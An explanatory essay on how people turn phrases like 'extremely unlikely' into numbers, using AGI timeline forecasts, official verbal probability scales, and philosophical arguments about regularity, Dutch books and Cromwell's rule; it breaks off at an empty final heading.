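# Turning "extremely unlikely" into a number: small probabilities in forecasting and in AI timelines

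## What does it mean to put a number on "extremely unlikely"?

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely something is. Some probabilities come from a long record, such as the spins of a roulette wheel or an insurer's table of house fires. Forecasters also give probabilities to events that will happen once or not at all, such as a particular election result or the invention of a machine. The number then expresses a person's degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. People usually express credences near zero in words like "extremely unlikely" or "no chance" rather than numbers, so a listener cannot tell whether the speaker means one chance in fifty or one in fifty million. The difference matters in forecasts of advanced AI, where confident people give figures hundreds or thousands of times apart for what sounds like the same event.

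### A forecast and its revisions

Yarrow Bouchard's *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 October 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do. Bouchard claimed that there was "essentially no chance" of it within seven years, and that it was less likely than Jill Stein running for the Green Party in 2028 and winning the US presidency. She put the probability at significantly less than 0.1% and said she was more than 95% confident in that.

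Her grounds were technical, as she argued that bigger versions of current systems would not reach general intelligence. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) lists six problems that she thought researchers must solve first: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), which she posted on 8 November and lightly corrected three weeks later, Bouchard kept the ceiling of 1 in 1,000 but wrote that her best guess might be below 1 in 10,000. She said that she was drawn towards a higher number only by a wish to stay near other people's forecasts, which she considered a bad habit.

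On 28 November she lowered her ceiling for AGI from 0.1% to 0.02% and moved the end date from 2032 to 2034. She had looked for a firmer version of the third-party comparison and found that in 2016 FiveThirtyEight, an election-forecasting site, gave the independent candidate Evan McMullin a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming president. She also compared AGI to being struck by lightning. A person's yearly risk of that is about 1 in 1.22 million, or about 1 in 135,000 over nine years, and AGI seemed to her less likely still. In a later comment Bouchard put AGI at much less than 0.01% for the next decade. These figures are all ceilings, so they don't contradict each other, but the highest is 135 times the lowest.

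The McMullin estimate is an odd benchmark. Fox 13's *FiveThirtyEight digs into data, says Evan McMullin presidency ‘unlikely’* (2016) reported that he needed to win Utah, keep both major candidates short of a majority in the Electoral College, and then win a vote in the House of Representatives, where each state delegation would have one vote. On the eve of the election, FiveThirtyEight gave him a 12% chance of winning Utah, according to the Washington Examiner's *McMullin’s Utah Momentum Stalls* (2016). Bouchard herself pointed out that Nate Silver, FiveThirtyEight's founder, had simply assumed a 10% chance that the House would pick McMullin. FiveThirtyEight called his prospects "unlikely, but far from impossible", yet Bouchard used an estimate for the same event to convey "essentially no chance".

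One reader saw no logical connection between a presidential election and AGI, and asked whether Bouchard now thought AGI five times less likely because she had looked up one candidate's odds. She answered that her belief had not changed, but that the number she first chose to express her intuition had been five times too high. The same reader thought that using numbers in this area obscures more than it explains. Bouchard partly agreed. She wrote that any sense of precision about AGI was an illusion, but that "extremely unlikely" was no better, because nobody could tell whether it covered a 5% chance, the chance of rolling a 20 on a twenty-sided die. Bouchard had also given a 95% confidence level, by which she meant that the right probability lay between 0% and 0.02%, and that 95 out of 100 such ranges would prove correct. A reader replied that this counted the uncertainty twice, and she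 concluded that it was simplest to state the probability without a confidence level.

The longest dispute was with Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Bouchard had also called it "extremely unlikely" that some new approach to AI would go from conception to working AGI in seven years. In his first comment under her post, Byrnes asked readers to imagine someone in 2018 describing the language models of 2025, and said that people would have called that extremely unlikely too. He first interpreted her phrase as "below 10%" and later as "below 0.1%", and said that he would not have bothered to reply to "below 20%". Bouchard then pointed out that she had never put a number on that step, so much of the argument had been about Byrnes's interpretation of her phrase.

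### Credence, odds and log-odds

A credence *p* has two other forms that make small values easier to handle. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

A credence of 10% therefore gives odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 1 to 9. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Multiplied by ten, with logarithms to base 10, they come out in decibels, the unit that engineers use for the loudness of sound:

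log-odds in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Even odds sit at 0 decibels. Likely events have positive values and unlikely ones negative values.

| Percentage | 1 in X | Odds | Log-odds (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | −9.5 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | −20 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | −30 |
| 0.02% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 to 4,999 | −37 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 | −60 |

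Percentage points are a poor way to compare very small probabilities. The gap between 1% and 0.01% is 0.99 of a percentage point, slightly less than the gap between 50% and 51%. But out of 10,000 events of each kind, about a hundred of the 1% events will happen and about one of the 0.01% events. An insurer who confused the two would set premiums wrong by a factor of a hundred. Log-odds show this difference clearly. Going from 1% to 0.01% is a step of about 20 decibels, the same as going from 50% to 1%, while going from 50% to 51% is less than a fifth of a decibel.

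Log-odds also make it easy to combine independent pieces of evidence, because their effects add. Suppose an observation is ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2034 as if it isn't. Someone who makes that observation should multiply their odds by ten, which adds 10 decibels. Three independent observations of this strength would take someone from −37 decibels to −7, or from 0.02% to about 17%. The same three would take someone who began at one in a million (−60 decibels) only to −30, or 0.1%. So two people who both say "extremely unlikely" today, and who agree about every later piece of evidence, can still end up with very different probabilities.

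### What the number is a number for

Forecasters can assign a credence only to a definite claim, and "AGI by 2034" is not one until they define AGI. Bouchard set four conditions for AGI. It must learn from as few examples as people do, even when they need only one, and it must match them in reliability, in adapting to new situations, and in producing new ideas.

Other definitions are much easier to meet. *AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) argued for a 10% chance of AGI within that year, drawing on public forecasts of "AGI". One of these was for "weak" AGI, on the forecasting site Metaculus. It requires a single system that passes a version of the Turing test (conversing well enough to pass for a person), scores at human level on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of a US college-entrance exam, and learns to complete the video game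 *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. A commenter, fergusq, objected that a laboratory could train one network on these tasks without making it good at anything else. Colbourn replied that a single system able to do such different things would in practice be general. fergusq also argued that people define AGI so differently that the word has become close to meaningless.

The estimates of 10% and 0.02% differ by a factor of 500, and Colbourn's window was one year while Bouchard's was nine. Only part of that gap is disagreement about AI. The rest comes from differences in what was being forecast, since one person could consistently give a high probability to the Metaculus conditions and a tiny one to Bouchard's.

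Partly for this reason, many forecasters prefer to ask about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, regardless of how it works. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, says he does not often think about timelines for AGI in a demanding sense, and thinks instead about AI with a certain economic impact. A system could transform the economy while still needing a million examples where a person needs one, so Bouchard's 0.02% is not an upper bound on the probability of transformative AI.

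### Why give a number, and is it false precision?

Bouchard at first resisted giving any figure, but she gave one because vagueness was hindering her argument. The wish to be understood is probably the most common reason for using numbers. The blogger Scott Alexander develops this reason in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines the head of an expert team who reports that people are "very unlikely" to land on Mars by 2050. They are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, but Pluto would take extraordinary luck and Andromeda would take new physics. More phrases could be invented to distinguish these cases, but everyone would have to learn what they mean, so it is easier to use percentages.

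People also need numbers to make decisions. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $2 billion is worth buying if the loss has a probability of 0.1%, because the expected saving is $2 million. At 0.02%, the expected saving is only $400,000, so the precaution isn't worth buying. Both probabilities could be described as "extremely unlikely", so the phrase alone isn't enough to decide whether to buy the precaution.

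Numbers also make a forecaster accountable, though only over many forecasts. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2034, that outcome will fit a credence of 0.02% and a credence of 10% almost equally well. With many forecasts, one can check the forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, but only if the forecasts are numerical. About one in a hundred of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 1% will happen. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

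Critics object that such estimates are falsely precise. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing a white ball is 40%, and anyone who doubts it can draw balls and count. Nobody can check the probability of a landing on Mars this way. Giving that probability as 45.11782% would sound absurd, and critics ask why 45% is any better, since both numbers seem to come from nowhere.

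The Astral Codex Ten essay replies, in part, that the critic has mistaken what a probability describes. Take a coin known to be fair, a coin biased towards an unknown side, and an unknown process whose results a stranger has sorted into two bins labelled "heads" and "tails". The right credence in heads is 50% in all three cases, although one knows a good deal about the first and almost nothing about the last. The number describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much study lies behind it can ask separately. People already accept this about words. A philosopher who has spent a lifetime on the existence of God and a teenager who has spent two seconds on it can both say "I'm not sure" without claiming too much.

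The other part is empirical. Alexander cites studies in which people who use probabilities often turn out to be well calibrated. When superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, say 23%, he adds, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than to 20%, so the last digit is informative. He also imagines that Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, gives a president a 17% chance of being impeached. An oil trader who relied on their number would do better over the years than one who relied on a number picked at random. A critic may refuse to call it a probability, but the trader should use it exactly as they would a probability.

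Alexander responds to the complaint that AI is too poorly understood for such estimates by arguing that a person with no knowledge at all should say 50%, and that anyone who finds 50% silly for the chance that AI destroys the world is drawing on some knowledge. The first claim is shaky because it depends on dividing the future into two outcomes, and someone equally ignorant who divided it into three would give each a probability of one third. The second claim seems right, and it also applies to Bouchard, whose low number came from definite beliefs about what current systems cannot do.

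The reply shows that a number can be honest even when nobody can count balls in an urn, but it doesn't show that people can estimate very small probabilities well. The figures Alexander uses to show skill are 17%, 20% and 23%, and when he recommends percentages he has in mind a scale of about a hundred whole-number steps. Bouchard's revision from 0.1% to 0.02% took place entirely below 1%, the lowest step above zero. Someone who can tell 20% from 23% may not be able to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 5,000. Bouchard raised this difficulty herself. She trusts a 1 in 25,000 chance of an asteroid strike when NASA calculates it. But if someone merely guessed that Jill Stein had a 1 in 25,000 chance of winning in 2028, she wrote, she would not know whether another person with much the same gut feeling would give that figure or one a hundred times higher or lower. That is 20 decibels in either direction,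 a range from 1 in 250 to 1 in 2.5 million.

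## What numbers do people have in mind when they say "unlikely"?

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the office's founders, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, who, like his staff, had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). This shook him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the board members had worked on the text together and still understood the phrase differently.

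Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first listed eleven phrases and assigned odds to each, but their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and kept only five levels between impossibility (0%) and certainty (100%). "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. "Chances about even" covered 40% to 60%. "Probably not" meant 30%, give or take about 10, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5.

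The scale has no phrase for anything between 0% and 2%. Kent's example of a hopeless case was a three-legged racehorse, which could possibly win although the odds against it were "overwhelming". But he also listed "odds overwhelming" as a synonym for "almost certain", which puts the horse in the same category as an event with a 1 in 14 chance. He also distrusted very small numbers in ordinary speech. He listed "a million to one" with "you're a shoo-in" among things people say lightly and with great confidence, so someone who says it may not mean a literal probability.

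Many of Kent's colleagues ignored the chart or laughed at it. Others, whom he called the "poets", argued that such definitions gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. According to a later CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in January 1976 with printing percentages in two of its major product lines. Several organisations have since adopted official scales, most of which still rely on words.

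### The bottom of the official scales

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US intelligence analysts to express likelihood using one of two sets of seven terms. The sets match term for term, and each pair has a percentage range. The lowest pair, "almost no chance" and "remote", covers 1% to 5%. The directive also forbids analysts to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, which would have ruled out Bouchard's claim to be 95% confident in a probability below 0.1%.

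The British Ministry of Defence's intelligence branch had a different scale, which Ho, Budescu and colleagues compared with the American one in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015). The two scales differed on every phrase. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a scale with an extra term at the bottom, "exceptionally unlikely". Harris, Tran and colleagues compared the IPCC's scale with the European Union's scale for the side effects of medicines in *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks Is Unlikely to Exist* (2022). One of the newest scales is for cancer imaging. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* (2026) presents four terms, agreed on by a panel of specialists, for how sure a radiologist is of a finding.

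| Scale | Lowest term | Range | Next term up | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | almost certainly not | about 2–12% | probably not | about 20–40% |
| US intelligence | almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | very unlikely | 5–20% |
| UK Defence Intelligence, as of 2015 | remote, highly unlikely | under 10% | improbable, unlikely | 15–20% |
| IPCC | exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | very unlikely | 0–10% |
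| Cancer imaging, 2026 | less likely | under 25% | possible | about 50% |
| EU medicines | very rare | up to 0.01% | rare | 0.01–0.1% |

One chance in fifty and one in a million are both "remote" on the British scale. The IPCC scale separates those two, but uses "exceptionally unlikely" for both one in two hundred and one in a million. The American scale has no term below 1%, so an analyst who believed any of Bouchard's figures for AGI would have no approved term for them. The directive tells analysts to take particular care with low-probability events that could have a high impact, but gives them no terms for telling such events apart.

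Only the EU scale reaches the range in which Bouchard revised her forecast. It describes how often a side effect occurs among patients, which doctors can count. The British medicines regulator recommends using the scale's words only with the figures attached, as in "very rarely (fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients treated)". The words also conflict with those of the other scales. A risk slightly above 10% is "very common" in a medicine leaflet, while one slightly below 10% is "very unlikely" in a climate report.

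### What people mean by the words

An official scale only helps if people understand its words as intended. David Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which appeared in the same issue of the CIA's journal as Kent's essay. Respondents gave each of 41 phrases a value from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, or rejected it as impossible to quantify. Wark counted a phrase as agreed if at least 70% of the answers lay within 10 points of the most common one. Sixteen phrases met this standard, including "unlikely", for which the most common answer was 20% and 80% of analysts were within 10 points of it. "Serious possibility" failed because only 49% of analysts were within 10 points of the most common answer.

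People agreed less about low probabilities than the results suggest. "Some slight chance" also passed, with 10% as the most common answer, but answers of 0% and 20% counted as agreeing, even though 0% means the event won't happen and 20% means it has one chance in five. Someone who took the phrase to mean one in a thousand could not choose anything between 0% and 10%. *Quantifying the qualities of language* describes another early survey, of employees at the System Development Corporation, whose answer scale ran from 0.01 to 0.99 and so could not record probabilities below 1% either. They put "quite likely" at 0.79 on average and "quite unlikely" at 0.11, rather than the 0.21 that would have made the two phrases symmetrical.

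Patients' understanding of a probability term can be far from its official meaning. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 33 studies covering 145 terms and found that the average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies. The EU's upper limit for "rare" is 0.1%, so even the lowest average is 70 times that limit.

Averages can exaggerate the misunderstanding, however, because a few people who answer 50% or more can pull the average far above what most people meant. When Ho and colleagues asked Canadian intelligence analysts which probability best matched "remote chance", the average was 23%, with a standard deviation of 31 points. Answers can't go below zero, so with a spread that wide, some analysts must have given very high answers. Some of them may have misread the task. The average for "very unlikely" was 19%, lower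 than for "remote chance", though the American scale ranks "remote chance" as the less likely of the two.

Harris and colleagues came closest to testing the small probabilities that matter here. They first asked 49 trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons in and around London how they describe the risks of an operation. Most said they used words more often than numbers, and together they listed 84 different expressions, 56 of them each given by only one surgeon. (Patients seem to want numbers, since most people preferred them, alone or together with words, in 10 of the 12 samples in the health review that asked about preferences.) Next, 44 surgeons and 60 members of the public gave numbers for the ten most popular expressions, and the public's numbers were higher for all ten. For "extremely rare", a typical surgeon gave a range only 0.1 percentage points wide, while a typical member of the public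 gave one of 2 points.

Harris and colleagues then reversed the question. They showed 100 members of the public ten probabilities from 0.01% to 60%, chosen to approximate what the surgeons had meant by their expressions, and asked for a phrase to describe each. Participants saw each probability as a percentage and a picture, and almost always as "1 in X" too. The researchers excluded people who answered only in numbers, and one who wrote "likely" every time, which left 94 participants. Only 14 of them gave a different phrase for every probability.

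"Unlikely" was the most popular choice for 0.5%, but 18 people also used it for 10%, and 17 used it for 0.1%. Only three people did both, so most of this variation came from different people using the same word for risks a hundred times apart. In log-odds, 0.1% and 10% are about 20 decibels apart, while the answers that disturbed Kent, 20% and 80%, are only 12 decibels apart. "Unlikely" therefore covered a wider range of odds than the phrase that had seemed so vague in 1951, though a much narrower one in percentage points.

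The experiment may overstate how readily people use "unlikely", because half of the participants had seen the word as the example in their instructions. It also tested laypeople who were given numbers and asked to put them into words, whereas someone forecasting AI usually starts from a belief. Still, the researchers dropped their plan to build a better vocabulary for surgeons and test it in a fourth study, because most people did not have enough phrases to tell the risks apart.

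### Why publishing a scale isn't enough

Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand probability words as the IPCC defines them, by asking people what the words meant in sentences from the panel's reports. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which summarises the results, readers' numbers often disagreed with the official ones, and giving people the table of definitions made only a slight difference. People read low probabilities as higher than the IPCC intended and high ones as lower.

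Ho and colleagues proposed building a scale from readers' own meanings instead. Between 331 and 352 Americans per phrase gave a lowest value, a highest value and a best estimate for "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". One method used only the best estimates. The researchers plotted how many people gave each value for "very unlikely" and for "unlikely", and put the boundary where the two curves crossed. The other method used all three values to work out, for each person, how well each probability fitted a phrase, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The researchers averaged these scores across people and assigned each probability to the phrase it fitted best. Under this method, "very unlikely" covered 0–15% and "unlikely" 15–40%.

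They then tested the new scales on people in Britain and Australia who had read eight sentences from an IPCC report with the official definitions available. The British readers' best estimates fell within the IPCC's ranges 27% of the time, within the first method's ranges 44% of the time, and within the second method's 50% of the time. For the Australians, the figures were 25%, 41% and 45%.

In a second study, Ho and colleagues built a scale from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. The British analysts' meanings matched the new scale 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American official scale and 56% for the British one. Some of this gain may come from the way the researchers asked. The Canadians rated only multiples of ten, and the researchers describe the British analysts' task as similar. If the British analysts also had only these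 options, none of their answers for "remote chance" could have fallen within the American range of 1–5%.

Even a scale that matched its readers' usage perfectly would not help much with very small probabilities. The new climate scale fits its readers better partly because "very unlikely" now extends to 15% rather than 10%. It leaves out "exceptionally unlikely", the IPCC's only term for probabilities below 1%, because the researchers studied the four phrases that the panel used most. Ho and colleagues criticise the American scale for neglecting very high and very low probabilities, which can matter a great deal to decision-makers. But their method can only find distinctions that people already make, so if people use one word for both 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, asking them what it means will not produce two categories.

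Readers interpret probability words more accurately when the numbers appear next to them. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways of showing the American intelligence scale to 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 66% of the time when the range was in the sentence, and 32% of the time when they saw no range. When the same people defined the terms themselves, outside any sentence, their answers matched the official range for "roughly even chance" almost perfectly but were too high for "almost no chance".

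Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which people still misread the words when the range was attached, though somewhat less when the number came before the word. They also cite a 2021 study by Mandel and Irwin, which found that adding words to a numerical range did not help readers, so it is unclear why the word is needed. A forecaster who means 0.02% also can't use "almost no chance (1–5%)" and would have to write their own number.

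### The same word in different settings

People's interpretations also depend on the event. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, reports that several earlier reviews found that each person uses a word fairly consistently, though people differ from one another. Other studies found that the same person's interpretation shifts with context, partly because people consider how common the event is. A "small chance" of rain probably suggests a higher number in Bergen than in Cairo.

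The number people have in mind also depends on how bad the event would be. Harris and colleagues cite five papers on this effect, one of which attributes it to politeness. A patient who hears that a serious complication is "unlikely" may suspect the surgeon is softening bad news, and so assume a higher probability than for a trivial complication.

Prior beliefs can have a similar effect. In a randomised experiment by Shou and colleagues, published in January 2025 and summarised by Physician's Weekly, people interpreted the same phrases differently in a medical setting than with no setting, and their prior beliefs drove the difference. Forecasts of AGI are exposed to both problems because many readers have firm views about when it will arrive and some expect it to be catastrophic. Two readers could therefore take different numbers from the same sentence.

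Dhami and Mandel point out in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that probability words, unlike numbers, have a direction, positive or negative, which can influence what listeners think and do. "There is some chance" draws attention to the event happening, and "it is unlikely" to its not happening, though both might describe a probability of 10%. Kent also wrote that if something important has a 30% chance, calling it "improbable" will sound much more negative than the writer intends. FiveThirtyEight's and Bouchard's phrases for a 1 in 5,000 chance differed in the same way, and a listener who heard only the words would think the two disagreed.

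Some speakers may have no number in mind. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter written for intelligence analysts, describes how people judge events that seem too unusual for past experience to guide them. They try to construct a story that leads from the present to the event, and if they can't think of a reasonable one, they call the event impossible or highly unlikely. Their failure to think of one is some evidence about how probable the event is, but the probability could still be one in thirty or one in thirty thousand.

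None of this matters if the listener would do the same thing either way. Harris and colleagues concede that the difference between a risk of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 10,000 might almost never change a patient's decision about surgery, so about five well-chosen phrases could be enough. That is a reasonable defence of using words for many everyday risks, but not for decisions like the precaution against a $2 billion loss, which depended on whether the probability was 0.1% or 0.02%. Only the EU's scale in the table has separate words for those two probabilities.

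## Is it incoherent to give an event probability zero?

Kent's scale gave impossible things 0%, but he did not count a win by his three-legged racehorse among them, because it could happen. Many philosophers and statisticians think every possible event should get a probability above zero, a requirement they call regularity. They would therefore call it a mistake to give the horse exactly zero chance of winning. Their arguments, some much better than others, are based on betting, learning, and what happens to the logarithm of a probability as it shrinks.

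### Bets that can lose but cannot win

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti identified a person's credence in an event with the price at which they would trade bets on it. Someone with a credence of 60% in rain would buy or sell a ticket worth £1 if it rains for 60p. If they also have a credence of 50% in dry weather, they would pay £1.10 in total for a rain ticket and a dry ticket. Exactly one ticket will pay £1, so they will lose 10p whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and de Finetti called credences coherent if nobody could make a Dutch book against them.

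Credences are coherent if and only if they obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three rules: no credence is below 0; a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", has a credence of 1; and the credence that one of two incompatible events will happen is the sum of the credences in each. Anyone who breaks a rule is open to a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that anyone who obeys all three is safe from one, provided that the number of bets is finite.

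The spectator can give the horse probability zero without breaking any of the rules, as long as she is also certain that it won't win. If the horse doesn't win, she breaks even on every bet made at her own prices, because a ticket on the horse costs nothing and pays nothing, and a ticket against it costs £1 and pays £1. So no bookmaker can guarantee that she loses money.

She can still make a foolish bet. Since she thinks a ticket on the horse is worthless, she is willing to give one away. If the horse loses she gains nothing, and if it wins she owes £1. In 1955 Abner Shimony proposed a stricter standard that rules this out. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) quotes his definition, under which betting rates fail if some series of bets can at best break even and would lose money in at least one possible case. This standard is now usually called strict coherence, though Shimony called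 it "coherence" and Kemeny called it "strict fairness". It is equivalent to regularity, and *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events* extends the equivalence to logics in which a statement can be partly true.

People can also assign an event probability zero without saying so, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew shows in *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018). Suppose someone gives 50% to rain tomorrow and 50% to a day that is both rainy and hot. That leaves zero probability for a cool, rainy day. A bookmaker can pay this person £5 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, and sell them a £5 ticket that pays £10 if it is rainy and hot. On a dry day neither ticket pays, and on a hot, rainy day the payouts cancel out. On a cool, rainy day the person loses £10, and they don't gain in any weather. Forecasters can easily make this mistake with small numbers, for instance by giving 1% to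 a war next year and 1% to a war next year that starts in the spring.

The argument for strict coherence is weaker than the argument for coherence, however. Anyone can avoid a Dutch book by refusing to bet, so the trouble with incoherent credences can't just be the lost money. On the reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds most defensible, a Dutch book reveals something like an inconsistency, because the person considers each bet fair although the bets can't all be fair together. The spectator's free ticket reveals no such inconsistency, because she thinks it is worth nothing and asks nothing for it. She also doesn't have to give it away, since she expects no gain or loss from doing so. She could keep her credence of zero and break ties by refusing any deal that might leave her worse off and can't leave her better off.

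That rule would not help if someone offered her a penny for the ticket. She would expect to be a penny better off for certain by selling it, even if the ticket paid £1 million. Someone who gave the horse one chance in 5,000 would want at least £200 for the same ticket. Few people who say something has zero chance would accept an unlimited liability for a penny, so most of them probably don't mean zero literally.

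Pettigrew points out that what strict coherence requires also depends on what counts as possible, and he leaves that question open. If anything that isn't self-contradictory counts, the spectator must keep a positive credence that a horse won yesterday's race even though she watched it come last. If only what she can't rule out counts, she can give a three-legged horse probability zero by claiming to know that it won't win. Her critics would then have to argue about what she knows, which the free ticket argument can't settle.

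### A zero never moves

Bayes' theorem is the rule for multiplying odds by the strength of new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended assigning a small probability to the moon being made of green cheese. He wrote that it could be as small as one in a million, but that without it, an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would have no effect on one's opinion. Suppose that such samples are a million times as likely if the moon is cheese as if it isn't. Odds of 1 to 999,999 then become 1,000,000 to 999,999, a credence of just over 50%. Someone who started at zero stays at zero, because multiplying odds of 0 by a million still gives 0. The table also shows the effect of a second mission that brings independent evidence of the same strength.

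| Credence before | After one mission | After two missions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 50% | about 99.9999% |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in a million | about 50% |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | about 1 in 10²⁴ | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lindley advised against giving a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except statements that are logically false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in August 1650 and begged its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

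This is a better argument than the one from betting because the spectator does lose something. People normally use evidence to correct their errors, and someone with a credence of zero can't do that on the question at hand. But the usual way of applying Bayes' theorem also produces zeros. Suppose a stranger has two fair coins and one with heads on both sides, picks one at random, and tosses three heads in a row. An observer who started with a credence of one third in the double-headed coin should now be at 80%. If the next toss lands tails, the observer should drop to zero and stay there, however many heads follow. Yet the stranger could have picked that coin, and the observer could have misread the toss.

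The observer gets stuck because, in the standard method, learning something means giving it a probability of 1. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for experiences that leave some doubt. Suppose the observer is only 99% sure that the fourth toss was a tail. If it was really a head, the credence in the double-headed coin should be 8/9, and if it was a tail, zero. Jeffrey's rule averages the two:

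0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 8/9 ≈ 0.9%

Another 20 heads in a row would bring the observer back to 99.99%. Anyone who accepts Cromwell's rule therefore has to apply it to their observations and memories as well as their predictions.

A real person isn't bound by their zero in the way the formula suggests. Someone who had given the cheese moon no chance could look at the samples, decide that zero had been a mistake, and start again with another number. Doing so wouldn't necessarily expose them to a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the betting argument for updating by Bayes' theorem shows at most that one should not plan in advance to update in some other way. But if they would change their mind on seeing the cheese, zero was a poor description of their opinion. A very small number, such as one in a billion, would have been more accurate and would have let them work out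 how much cheese they needed to see.

### Minus infinity

On the log-odds scale, going from 99.99% to 99.999% takes 10 decibels of evidence, and each further nine takes another 10. Since 100% is at plus infinity and 0% is at minus infinity, no finite number of such steps reaches either. In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that 0 and 1 should not count as probabilities. He compares them to infinity, which is not an integer because counting upwards never reaches it.

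Yudkowsky's proposal goes further than Lindley's because it makes no exception for logic. He concedes that probability theorists would have to re-prove any theorem that relies on all the possibilities adding up to 1. But he doesn't think real possibilities ever add up to certainty. A die might land on its edge, or a meteor might hit it, so even "it will show a number from 1 to 6" is not completely certain.

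If 0 and 1 were not probabilities, theorists would lose more than a few proofs. Suppose someone has a credence of 30% in rain and 70% in no rain. The rule for incompatible events adds these, giving "it will rain or it won't" a credence of 1. If 1 is not a probability, then either this sentence has no probability or the rule is wrong. The possibility of a meteor hitting a die doesn't avoid the problem, because "the die will show a number from 1 to 6, or it won't" already allows for it. For the same reason, "it will rain and it won't" needs a credence of 0.

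The fact that log-odds are infinite at zero doesn't prove anything about zero either. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, but a bank account can still be empty. On the plain odds scale, as Yudkowsky himself points out, a probability of 0 becomes odds of 0, and only certainty goes to infinity. Yet being certain that the horse won't win is the same as giving its victory a credence of zero, so if one is a possible belief, the other is too. Similarly, if we rewrote every probability *p* as 1 / (*p* − 0.5), the formula would be undefined at 50%, but a fair coin would still have a 50% chance of landing heads.

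Log-odds are a less arbitrary choice than that formula because they measure evidence, and this part of the argument holds: no finite amount of evidence can take a positive credence to zero. Seeing tails ruled out the double-headed coin only because the observer had already assigned zero probability to such a coin landing tails. The argument still gives a good reason to distrust zeros about coins, horses and the moon, but Cromwell's rule already covers those cases.

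Yudkowsky's doubts about logic also have some merit. A person may have no idea whether a complicated formula is a logical truth, and a credence of 50% then seems more reasonable than certainty. Yet if the formula is a logical truth, coherence requires a credence of 100%. But this is a reason to think that coherence is too strict a standard for people who can't work out everything that follows from their beliefs, rather than a reason to remove 1 from the probability scale.

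Forecasters also face an infinite penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores them by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecaster loses 4.6 points when an event happens that they gave 1%, 13.8 points if they gave it one in a million, and infinitely many if they gave it zero. Later successes can't make up for an infinite loss. Other rules have no such penalty. One common rule takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1, so a forecaster loses 1 point for a wrong 0% and 0.98 for a wrong 1%. The infinite penalty is therefore a reason to avoid zero under the logarithmic rule, but it doesn't show that zero is irrational in itself.

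### When there are too many outcomes

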